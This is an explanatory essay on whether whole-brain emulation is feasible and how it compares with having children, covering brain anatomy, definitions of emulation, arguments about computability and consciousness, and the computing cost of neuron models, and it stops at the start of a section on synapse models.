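# Whole-brain emulation: whether it is feasible, and what it would offer over having children

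## What a brain emulation is and what it is compared with

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to copy a brain into a computer. Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) gave the idea its standard form, which is to scan one particular brain in detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. The model should then act much as the original brain would have. If this worked on a human brain, the result would be one more human-level mind. Having a child, then raising and educating it, also produces a human-level mind. That takes about two decades and a good deal of money, but it works and requires no theory of the brain.

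Nobody has emulated a human brain, or a mouse's. Researchers have built models that span the nervous systems of a worm, a larval fish and a fruit fly, but *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) counts none of them as fully accurate. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. Even so, *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons) finds it plausible that today's readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably decades from now.

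Emulation could compete with having children only if a computer can do what a brain does at a practical speed and an affordable price, and if someone can get the necessary data out of a real brain. The resulting model would also have to be intelligent, rather than only show brain-like activity, and be worth having even though reproduction already works.

Even if every engineering problem were solved, emulation might still not be worth choosing over having children. Evolution and development provide most of the settings in a child's brain, and its cells keep adjusting themselves without anyone's help. Whoever builds an emulation has to measure those settings. But software can run in many copies, and Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic impact of copyable brains could be immense.

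### The parts of a brain

A neuron is a cell specialised for signalling. Its branches collect signals from other cells, and usually one long fibre carries its own signal away. Most neurons signal with spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second. A synapse is the junction through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike.

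Neuromodulators, such as dopamine and many small proteins called neuropeptides, are signalling chemicals that act more broadly. They change how neurons and synapses respond, so the same wiring can behave differently in a hungry animal and a fed one. Brains learn through plasticity, which is lasting change in synapses or neurons.

A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain, or in part of one, and the synapses between them. It leaves out much of what a full description of the brain would include. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, characterise the network's state by ion concentrations, receptor densities and phosphorylation patterns (small chemical tags on proteins), which a bare wiring map does not include.

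The usual figure for the human brain is 86 billion neurons, compared with about 300 in the worm *C. elegans*, 140,000 in a fruit fly and 70 million in a mouse. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) traced the human figure to a study of only four male brains, and calculated that a sample of four can narrow the average no further than 73 to 99 billion. The one other full count Goriely found, from five elderly women, gave 61 to 73 billion. Lent (2025), whose group had counted the women's brains, defended the 86 billion figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons* and stressed how hard post-mortem work on human brains is. The dispute hardly matters for emulation, because an error of a third in the neuron count is small compared with the uncertainty about how much computing each neuron needs, which runs to several powers of ten.

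The standard estimate for synapses is 164 trillion, which covers only the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. It comes from *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), which sampled tissue from five young men under the electron microscope and found that counts varied between brains by about 17%. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review, puts roughly 16 billion neurons in the cerebral cortex, which is nearly all neocortex, so each cortical neuron has something like 10,000 synapses. The same review counts 84 billion non-neuronal cells in the brain. Most of those are glia, long regarded as support tissue, and how many of their effects a model has to include is an open question.

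### Simulation and emulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. Sandberg and Bostrom borrowed their distinction from computer science, where an emulator reproduces a machine's low-level functions so that its programs can run on a different machine. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causes that produce them.

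They also define simulation and emulation formally. The brain has state x(t) at time t and receives inputs I. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition excludes a model whose internals are unrelated to the brain's and which gives the right outputs only because someone chose G to produce them.

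Requiring an emulation to match the original brain's outputs exactly is too strict, because brains very plausibly contain chaotic dynamics. In a chaotic system, a minute difference at the start grows until two runs diverge, however good the model is. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only stay below the level of the brain's own noise. The emulation would then do something the original might have done, and we could expect little more of the original itself on a second run.

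Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction and tie it to "a chosen level of biophysical detail". A model that treats each neuron as a single electrical unit might qualify as an emulation at the level of spikes but be only a crude approximation at the level of the cell's ion channels, the pores that produce the spikes. So the claim that a program emulates a brain is incomplete without a stated level. Experts also disagree about which level would be enough. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, most answers ranged from networks of spiking neurons down to the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell, and a few participants chose coarser or finer levels.

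To show why the difference matters in practice, Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a large language model trained on one person's diary. It learns the statistical patterns of the text and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory, because the emulation includes its physical trace, or report that there is none. The diary holds far less information than is needed to specify the writer's brain.

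This is a thought experiment, and nobody can yet build the emulation it describes. The comparison also favours emulation, because a diary records very little of a life. Schons grants that the imitation improves as the model gets more of a person's writing, speech and behaviour. With a rich enough record, the imitation and the emulation might be hard to tell apart on most questions. They would still differ on matters that left no trace in the record, and those may be much of what counts for anyone who hopes to preserve a particular person.

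### How much a model must include

A definition by "internal causes" leaves room for generous labelling, so Zanichelli and colleagues introduce the term *minimal brain emulation* for the least a model must have before it counts as an emulation at all. The web edition, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues' *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), gives the requirements in plain words. The model must

- cover approximately all of the brain's neurons;
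- follow an accurate connectome at the level of synapses;
- represent the diversity of cell types;
- use at least point neurons, meaning units without branches;
- run at the timescale of spikes.

A model that meets all of these requirements may still not be faithful, so researchers have to measure faithfulness separately by comparing the model's predictions with a real brain. Schons also proposes a considerably stricter working definition, the "biologically faithful" emulation.

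| | Minimal emulation (Zanichelli and colleagues) | Biologically faithful emulation (Schons) |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring | Accurate connectome at synapse level | Verified wiring diagram of all neurons |
| Cells | Diverse cell types | Diverse neurons and non-neural cells |
| Neuron model | Point neurons or better | Many connected compartments per neuron |
| Timing | Scale of spikes | Milliseconds |
| Plasticity | Not on the list | Full growth and pruning of connections |
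| Neuromodulators | Not on the list | Interacting systems with feedback |
| Body | Not on the list | Virtual body |

The bottom three rows matter most for comparing an emulation with a child. A program could meet the minimal definition without being able to learn, and an emulated human mind that couldn't learn would offer little benefit for the effort of making it.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but the criteria exclude it because it does not reproduce any human's connectome. Schons explains that the researchers had to extrapolate its wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and that they gave each neuron about 600 synapses on average, a fraction of the real number.

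Zanichelli and colleagues first set the threshold for a "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons in the target brain. The web edition raises it to 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume. Under the 90% rule, a model of a human brain could omit 8.6 billion of its 86 billion neurons, and these could include more than half of the neurons in the cerebral cortex, on which language and planning depend. The volume condition largely prevents this, because the cortex makes up a much larger share of the brain's volume than of its neurons. The best-known fruit fly model, by Shiu and colleagues, includes about 127,400 of the fly's roughly 140,000 neurons, or 91%, so it meets the older threshold but not the newer one.

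### From a living brain to a running model

To build an emulation, researchers first record the activity of neurons in a living brain, and stimulate or silence some of them to see what changes. After the subject dies, they fix the brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices, image the slices and trace every neuron and synapse through the images. They identify the types of cell and, where they can, the molecules at each synapse. They use these data to set the model's parameters, such as the strength of each synapse. They then run the model on a computer, connect it to a real or virtual body with senses and movement, and compare what it does with recordings and behaviour that they did not use to set the parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that researchers should respond to mismatches by going back to collect better data.

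### Three different goals

Arguments about emulation often go wrong because people want different things from it. One person may want a generic human-like brain, another a copy of a particular person, and a third a model for doing science. These goals require different data, and having a child is a much closer substitute for some than for others.

A generic human-like brain would have ordinary human abilities but would not be a copy of any particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a species-generic emulation and require it to show the full range of behaviour typical of the species, including the capacity to learn. They rank it above a "functional" emulation, which produces recognisable brain activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep, but need not be able to do anything useful. A generic brain could presumably do without the exact synapses that hold one person's memories, provided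 its wiring was typical of a human brain. Somebody would then have to educate it, as they would a child, who is also a new human mind with a full capacity to learn and no memories of an earlier life.

Copying a particular person is more demanding. Sandberg and Bostrom count an emulation as a copy of an individual if its activity resembles that of the original brain more than that of any other, and if it keeps most of the original's memories and skills. If the original was an animal, someone who knew it should be able to recognise the emulation. The scan therefore has to capture whatever physical detail stores what this one person learned. A copied engineer would already be trained, so none of the copies would need a long upbringing. For somebody who wants to preserve an existing person, a child is no substitute for such an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom list as separate success criteria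 whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person or only someone very like them, but they mostly set both questions aside.

Most neuroscientists who build brain models want to use them for research. Zanichelli and colleagues mention that the models could give insight into perception and memory, and speed up the testing of treatments for neurological and psychiatric illness. They also report a hope that AI systems with a brain-like architecture would be easier to align with human values. That hope first drew Schons to the subject, but Schons is now less certain about it.

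A brain model can be useful to science without covering the whole brain or being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work in which Wang and colleagues trained a deep neural network on 900 minutes of recordings from the visual cortex of mice. The network predicted how individual neurons would respond to new images, but its internal parts do not correspond to the mouse's circuits, so by the definitions above it is a simulation. In November 2026, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) described a far larger plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists mean to gather over five years. Doubts remain about whether the plan is feasible and whether the model would be useful. A model can be called a "digital twin" for predicting recordings well without holding anyone's memories, though the phrase suggests a copied person.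 The alternatives to such a model are laboratory animals, clinical trials and simpler models, and it can be worth building without reproducing a mind.

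## Whether a brain can be computed in principle

A process is computable if some program could reproduce it given enough time and memory. It is tractable if a machine that people could actually build would finish the job in useful time. Emulation requires the brain to be both, and some computable processes are intractable. Sandberg and Bostrom consider an extreme case in which each of the roughly 10¹⁶ microtubules in the brain's neurons (protein tubes that help the cell keep its shape) stores one quantum bit, and all of them work together. An ordinary computer would have to keep track of 2 to the power of 10¹⁶ numbers, a figure about three thousand trillion digits long. A program could do this in principle, but no ordinary computer could run it.

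The number of operations per second (FLOP/s) a realistic brain model needs affects whether running it is tractable, but this matters only if the brain is computable at all.

### The argument for computability

The mathematical starting point is the Church-Turing thesis. It holds that a Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer with unlimited memory, can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. The thesis is about procedures and says nothing about brains, so the argument also needs some premises about physics:

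1. The brain is a physical system. Its next state depends on its present state, its inputs and perhaps some chance.
2. Given enough time and memory, a program can approximate the known physics of such a system to any finite precision.
3. Thermal noise and unreliable synapses disturb the brain all the time, so it cannot rely on differences much smaller than those disturbances.
4. A program that approximates the brain more finely than its noise would therefore behave in a way that the brain itself might have behaved.

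Few neuroscientists would dispute the first premise. The second needs its qualification about finite precision. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, points out that continuous variables, true randomness and chaos cannot be computed exactly, and is unconvinced by the bold claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system does. He also grants that programs routinely approximate such processes. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third premise, that an approximation is enough.

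The required precision is modest. Each bit a program uses to store a signal raises the ratio of signal to rounding error by about 6 decibels. A neuron's voltage swings through about 100 millivolts when it fires. Sixteen bits divide that range into steps of 1.5 microvolts, while Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings from brain tissue at tens of microvolts. Ordinary computers routinely use 32 or 64 bits.

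Randomness in the brain is no great obstacle either. Some processes in a synapse involve so few molecules that their outcome depends on chance, which a model can simulate by drawing random numbers. If software's pseudorandom numbers were not good enough, an engineer could attach a physical device that produces true randomness. This approach would fail only if the brain's apparent noise contained a hidden pattern that the brain needed to function, and there is no evidence that it does.

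### Chaos and the noise floor

Chaos looks like a serious problem for the third premise, because it would magnify even the rounding errors in an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom cite work showing that as few as three connected neurons can behave chaotically.

But chaos also magnifies the brain's own noise. If someone looks at the same photograph a hundred times, their neurons respond a little differently each time. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard uses this variation as its noise floor, so an emulation can differ from the original by no more than the original differs from itself across repeated trials.

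Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, compare the brain with the weather. Tiny numerical differences soon make a forecast for a particular day unreliable, but the atmosphere's dynamics confine it to a limited set of states called an attractor. A computer model can therefore reproduce how hurricanes form, how large they get and how fast they move, even though it cannot predict where one will be next year. An emulated person could likewise keep the original's character and abilities while making different choices on a given day.

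The analogy holds only if the model's errors are unbiased as well as small. If a model lets synapses strengthen slightly too easily, the error on any one day might be far below the noise. But the error is always in the same direction, so it adds up, and after a simulated year the emulation could have different habits, or epilepsy. The noise floor is also hard to measure. Nobody can return a brain to exactly the same state, so the variation between trials includes changes in attention and tiredness, and a test that counts all of it as noise will be too lenient.

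### Gödel's theorem

Some critics think that human reasoning shows that the brain cannot be computed. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms with mechanical rules of proof) rich enough for arithmetic contains a true statement that it cannot prove. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued that a human can see that this statement is true, and concluded that minds cannot be machines.

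The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a more careful version, which Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out in steps. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that I am sound, meaning I prove only truths, so F must be sound. F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F, must then be sound too. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but by Gödel's theorem F′ cannot prove it. So my reasoning goes beyond the system that was supposed to capture it.

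The weak step in the argument is the claim "I know that I am sound". Mathematicians make mistakes, and even one who never did would have to know that a formal system describing their own reasoning, perhaps an astronomically long one, contains no contradiction. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) notes that Turing had already suggested giving up the assumption of consistency. The logician Stanisław Krajewski proved that every possible variant of the argument ends in a vicious circle, an inconsistency or the acceptance of a false statement.

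A weaker conclusion still holds, which logicians call Gödel's disjunction. Roughly, either no program can generate a person's mathematical output, or that output is inconsistent, or there are truths of arithmetic that the person will never prove. Anyone who thinks the brain is computable can accept the second or third option, since both sound like ordinary descriptions of people. Besides, an emulation would calculate voltages and chemical concentrations rather than derive theorems, and those calculations could be correct even if the emulated mathematician got a proof wrong.

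### Quantum effects

Penrose needed a physical process that no program could simulate, and ordinary quantum mechanics does not supply one. A conventional computer can calculate what a quantum system will do, though the computation required may grow exponentially with the system's size. So Penrose proposed new physics, in which gravity makes quantum states collapse in a non-computable way. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that these collapses happen in microtubules. In their theory, called orchestrated objective reduction, a microtubule protein can be in a superposition, with two arrangements at once. The superposition collapses after a time t = ħ/E, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and E is the superposition's gravitational energy.

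To play a part in the brain's computation, a superposition would have to last about as long as the brain's own processes, which take between a thousandth and a tenth of a second. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, estimated how quickly this happens. For a neuron to be both firing and resting, about a million sodium ions would have to be on both sides of its membrane at once, some 10 nanometres apart. A single collision with a water molecule is enough to fix where an ion is. Tegmark calculated that superpositions would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a firing neuron and 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule.

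Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, conceded that superpositions of neural firing are unlikely, but disputed Tegmark's figure for microtubules. Tegmark had assumed that the two arrangements in a superposition are at least 24 nanometres apart, whereas their theory needs a separation of only about the size of an atomic nucleus. With this and other corrections, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, or as much as a tenth of a second if ordered water shields the microtubules. Their estimates and Tegmark's thus span twelve powers of ten. *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop* (2026) attributes this range to a criterion whose result depends on disputed microscopic inputs.

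Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, questioned a different assumption, that each disturbance from the surroundings is independent of the last. The motions of real molecules stay related for a short while, known as the memory time. Dewan concludes that neurons remain classical but that Tegmark's figure is no longer an upper limit for microtubules. This correction gives the hypothesis little help. In Dewan's formula, the superposition lasts for the square root of Tegmark's time multiplied by the memory time of the surroundings. Given Tegmark's time of 10⁻¹³ seconds, a superposition could last one millisecond only if the memory time were 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, whereas the memory time of water is at most about 10⁻¹³ seconds.

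*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports that since 2014 the Penrose-Hameroff theory has been able to work with collapses after only 10⁻⁷ seconds, though these must involve about 10¹⁵ tubulins, the protein units of microtubules. By Dewan's formula, that still requires a memory of a tenth of a second.

Some experimental work should be weighed against these calculations. Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues for the theory, partly from evidence that inhaled anaesthetics act on microtubules. Ma and Wang describe rats that were harder to anaesthetise after receiving a microtubule-stabilising drug. This suggests that microtubules play a role in anaesthesia, but the role could be entirely classical. In other experiments, light energy travelled further along isolated microtubules than simple classical hopping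 readily explains, and anaesthetics shortened the distance. Most of this evidence comes from preparations outside the living brain, and *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* finds no demonstration of quantum processing by microtubules in a living animal.

If the brain were a quantum computer, emulation would be far harder but not necessarily impossible. Sandberg and Bostrom calculate that if each neuron's microtubules formed a separate quantum computer, an emulation would need 10¹¹ connected machines of 130,000 quantum bits each. The argument for computability would fail only if quantum collapse were non-computable, as Penrose proposes, and nobody has observed a non-computable process in a brain or anywhere else.

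### Analogue computation

The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis and the mathematician Ronald Cicurel argue that no Turing machine can simulate a brain, because the brain is partly analogue. In their view, spikes interact with the continuous electromagnetic fields that neurons generate, and a digital program cannot capture the result. Seth also lists these fields, along with fine-grained timing and freely diffusing chemicals, among the brain processes that might not be computational.

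In theory, an analogue device that stored and used real numbers with unlimited precision could calculate things that no Turing machine can. But it would need every digit, and thermal noise wipes out all but the first few. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore think it very unlikely that brains gain any extra computing power this way. They add that if emulations kept failing for no apparent reason, that would be some evidence that brains do have this power.

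The brain's electromagnetic fields can be calculated. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a model could divide the brain into about 1.4 trillion small compartments and store the field values for all of them in around 10 terabytes of memory. The processing would be comparable to that of a detailed model of every neuron and glial cell. So if Nicolelis and Cicurel are right that the fields matter, a model has to include them and will need more memory and processing. Their stronger conclusion, that no program could be adequate, would hold only if the brain used differences smaller than its own noise.

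Seth has another argument, about energy use, which draws on Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it can move from one machine to another, but this requires hardware that uses energy to keep every 1 a 1 and every 0 a 0. Brains use very little energy, so Seth infers that any computation they do probably cannot be separated from the tissue doing it. A digital computer could still simulate that tissue approximately, but it would use energy to maintain precision that the brain does without, which is a reason to expect an emulation to use more energy than the original.

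### Whether there is a level at which detail can stop

Simulating a human brain atom by atom is impractical, so emulation depends on a coarser description being enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call the condition that makes this possible "scale separation", meaning that events at a small scale affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. A computer chip meets this condition, so programmers can ignore its exact electric currents and consider only whether each one counts as a 1 or a 0. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so predicting its large-scale flow requires simulating the small eddies too.

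In the brain, the cut-off might be at the synapse, if a simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes its strength could replace its chemistry. It might be lower, at the level where a model can track concentrations instead of individual molecules. Noise in the brain does not settle where the cut-off is, because small causes can sometimes have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed.

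They accept that if no such level exists between the atom and the whole brain, whole-brain emulation is infeasible. A model at any scale above the atom would miss causes at smaller scales. It might still be useful for studying one process, but it would not reproduce the brain's internal causes. An atom-by-atom program would still exist in principle, but running it would be intractable.

The physicist Richard Jones, writing in The Conversation, thinks there is no reason to expect a convenient level. Transistors' physical states map cleanly onto ones and zeros because engineers designed them to, but nobody designed the brain, so its operations need not map onto digital logic at all. Seth describes how Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure computer chips. Some of the resulting circuits depended on how close their components were to the chip's power supply, and others worked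 only at certain room temperatures, so a copy of the logic diagram would have missed what made these circuits work.

Jones asks for more than emulation needs, though. A model can approximate continuous quantities such as voltages and concentrations, as a weather model does with pressure and temperature, so the brain does not have to contain ones and zeros. Someone who measured the layout and temperature of Thompson's circuits could model them too. Brains also seem less delicate than those chips. Cells constantly replace their proteins, and people keep their memories and skills through fevers and minor injuries, so the exact position of each molecule cannot matter much. Modellers would still have to work out which quantities to keep. Seth mentions new mathematical measures of how far a system's large-scale behaviour can be predicted without its fine detail, and applying them to neural recordings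 could start to replace intuition with data.

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) argues that computationalism, the view that the mind is a kind of computer, does not establish that emulation is feasible, because it leaves open which physical details carry the computation. Neuromodulators and hormones change how people feel and act without altering the brain's wiring, as sedatives show. This challenges enthusiasts' common assumption that the connectome is enough. Mandelbaum concludes that defenders must either look for the mind's working parts below the level of the neuron or accept that consciousness depends on biology itself. Looking below the neuron requires much more data and removes emulation's main attraction, which was that it seemed to need little understanding of the brain.

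This seems right as an argument against copying only the wiring, but it has less force against Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which never relied on wiring alone. They thought a model would very likely need even neuromodulators that scientists have yet to discover, but expected these to be fairly easy to add because they would resemble the known ones. Mandelbaum's point about data still applies, since somebody has to measure every additional kind of chemical in a real brain. How much measurement this adds depends on where the separation of scales lies, which can only be settled empirically, not by arguments about computation.

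### Whether a computed brain would think

An accurate emulation of a brain might only describe thinking, as a weather model describes rain without making anything wet. The philosopher John Searle made this objection in 1980 with his Chinese room thought experiment. In it, a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook to answer Chinese questions in Chinese symbols, and gives perfect answers without understanding any of them. Searle concluded that following a program is never enough for understanding. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he thought that consciousness may need the causal powers of particular biological processes, which a program that has only the same structure would lack.

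Whether a simulation is as good as the real thing depends on what people want from it. Simulated rain cannot water a field, but a simulated calculator really does add, as a reader's comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* observes. A calculator produces information, which is the same whichever machine produces it. Much of what people want from a brain is also information, such as an answer, a plan or a command to a muscle. If an emulated engineer designed a sound bridge, people could build a real one from the design.

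Seth distinguishes intelligence, which concerns what a system can do, from consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system. Seth borrows a definition of intelligence as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and an emulation could meet it whether or not Searle is right about understanding and experience.

The best-known argument that an emulation would also be conscious comes from David Chalmers. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon parts that respond to every input exactly as the original cells did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the resulting silicon brain has no experience, experience must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded gradually while the person went on sincerely describing vivid colours and pains. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that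 the experience would remain.

Seth collects several replies to the argument. Ned Block says it begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biology, it would change during the operation, and the person might not notice. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao doubt that the replacement parts could ever match real neurons. Cao's example is nitric oxide, a signalling gas that passes through cell membranes, so a silicon part would have to detect it in an unworkable number of places.

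Cao's objection matters for intelligence as well as consciousness, because a brain of mismatched parts would behave differently. It is a stronger objection to silicon implants than to software, because implants have to deal with real gas in living tissue, while an emulation only has to calculate the gas's concentration. Sandberg and Bostrom think a fairly coarse grid would be enough for this calculation, because the gas spreads quickly and widely. An emulation also does not have to match each neuron exactly, as long as its errors stay within the noise floor and do not build up.

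Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but more plausible as systems become more brain-like or more life-like. An emulation would be very brain-like in its organisation, but it would still be a digital program, so many of Seth's doubts would apply to it. Others welcome the view but disagree with Seth about its basis. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, thinks Seth is probably wrong to build on the theory that brains work mainly by prediction. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems.

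Klatzmann and Doerig distinguish two versions of biological naturalism, which differ in what they imply for behaviour. The first holds that a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack consciousness because it is made of the wrong material. They argue that no experiment could support this, since the machine would pass every test that a person passes. For the same reason, this version gives no grounds for expecting an emulation to be less capable than a person. The second holds that living tissue can process information in ways that no machine can. If that is true, emulations may well be less capable, and researchers could find this out by building them. Researchers can therefore ask whether an emulation would behave intelligently without first settling what consciousness is. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly claim that an emulation good enough to do a human job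 requires no strong metaphysical assumptions.

Mandelbaum is less sure that the two questions can be answered separately. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation without feelings might have no desires. On many theories a creature without desires has no beliefs either, and Mandelbaum suspects that such uploads would be giant calculators that do nothing of their own accord. A model that leaves out the chemistry of motivation does run this risk. But if the model includes that chemistry and its effects on neurons, the same chain of causes that gets a hungry person out of a chair will send the same commands to the emulation's virtual legs. The emulation will then go to the kitchen, even if someone still denies that it truly wants food.

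People who want an emulation to do engineering or research don't need to settle first whether it would be conscious, but people who hope to survive as an emulation, or to create another person with a life of their own, do. Hardly anybody doubts that a child will be conscious, and no argument or experiment has yet given the same confidence about a program.

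## Simulating neurons and synapses, and the computing power it takes

The computing power an emulation needs depends mostly on how much detail it simulates in each neuron and synapse. A human brain has so many synapses that one extra operation per synapse per time step would add more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, roughly the full capacity of a leading scientific supercomputer.

A program simulates a neuron by dividing time into short steps, often 0.1 milliseconds long, and calculating the neuron's state at the end of each step from its state at the start. Modellers choose how much of the cell the state describes.

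### Neuron models

The simplest model in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It is a point neuron, with no branches, and it treats the cell's membrane as a capacitor that stores charge and a resistor that lets it leak away. Its only variable is the voltage u:

τ · du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R · I(t)

Here u_rest is the resting voltage, I is the current arriving from synapses, R is the membrane's resistance, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast the charge leaks. Under a separate rule, the program records a spike and resets u when u reaches a threshold.

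Suppose a neuron has a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. A steady current switches on, strong enough to raise the voltage by 30 millivolts if there were no threshold. In the first step of 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage rises by 0.1/20 × 30 = 0.15 millivolts. Each later step adds slightly less, because the leak grows as the voltage moves away from rest. After 22 milliseconds the voltage reaches −50. The program then sends a spike to every neuron on this cell's list of targets and resets the voltage to −70. If the current continues, the neuron spikes every 22 milliseconds, or about 45 times a second. With half the current, the voltage would level off at −55 and the neuron would never spike.

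Each step takes about 4 operations, so the model needs about 4 operations per millisecond with 1-millisecond steps and 40 with 0.1-millisecond steps. Zanichelli and colleagues give the same range. The model captures the basic way a neuron adds up its inputs and fires. It omits the ion channels and the shape of the spike, and it cannot produce the bursts of spikes that many real neurons fire.

Eugene Izhikevich's model adds a second variable, u, for the cell's recovery after a spike (the voltage is now v):

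dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u)

When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program sets v to c and adds d to u. By adjusting only the four parameters a, b, c and d, a modeller can imitate the firing patterns of many kinds of neuron without representing the sodium and potassium currents behind them. If d is small, for example, each spike adds only a little to u, so the cell fires a burst of several spikes before u grows enough to stop it. The model takes 10 to 40 operations per millisecond when run in coarse time steps. But its behaviour changes with the size of the step, and an accurate run can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond, which removes most of its computational advantage over more physical models.

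Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley built the classic physical model from experiments on the giant nerve fibre of a squid. The membrane has one conductance for sodium, another for potassium and a third for the leak:

C · dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacitance, each g is a maximum conductance, and each E is the voltage at which the corresponding current stops. The variables m, h and n run from 0 to 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Each has its own equation, in which the speed of the gates depends on the voltage. When an input raises the voltage, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further. Then h falls, which shuts the sodium channels, while n rises and potassium flows out, so the voltage drops again. The equations therefore produce a spike with a realistic shape without a preset threshold. Computing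 the voltage and the three gate variables takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand operations per millisecond.

All three models can treat a neuron as a single point, but the voltage in a real neuron differs from branch to branch. A compartment model divides the cell into segments, gives each one its own equations, and adds a current between neighbouring segments that is proportional to their voltage difference. This lets a branch produce a local spike, or respond more strongly when two inputs arrive on it together. Detailed models use dozens to thousands of compartments, though two to five may be enough in many situations. Simulating a neuron with five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments takes about 3,450 operations per millisecond, according to the operation counts behind Zanichelli and colleagues' estimates. This five-compartment model still leaves out most of the chemistry inside the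 cell.

Molecular dynamics simulates individual atoms. It can show how an ion passes through a channel, but most runs cover only picoseconds to nanoseconds, while many important channel processes take milliseconds or longer. Each step covers about two femtoseconds, so simulating a millisecond takes 500 billion steps. One channel, with the membrane and water around it, contains about 100,000 atoms. Even at only 100 operations per atom per step, simulating this one channel for a millisecond would take roughly 5 × 10¹⁸ operations, so this level of detail is far from usable for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect molecular dynamics to help only indirectly, by supplying numbers for coarser models.

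| Neuron model | Operations per millisecond, one neuron | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons in real time |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4–40 | 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, coarse steps | 10–40 | 9 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | A few hundred to over 1,000 | About 3 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, five compartments | About 3,450 | 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Molecular dynamics | About 5 × 10¹⁸ for a single ion channel | Out of reach |

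Nobody knows which of these levels an emulation needs. Studies that compare the models have reached different conclusions about which needs the least computing power at a given accuracy, because the answer depends on the test, the measure of error and the programming.

### Synapse models

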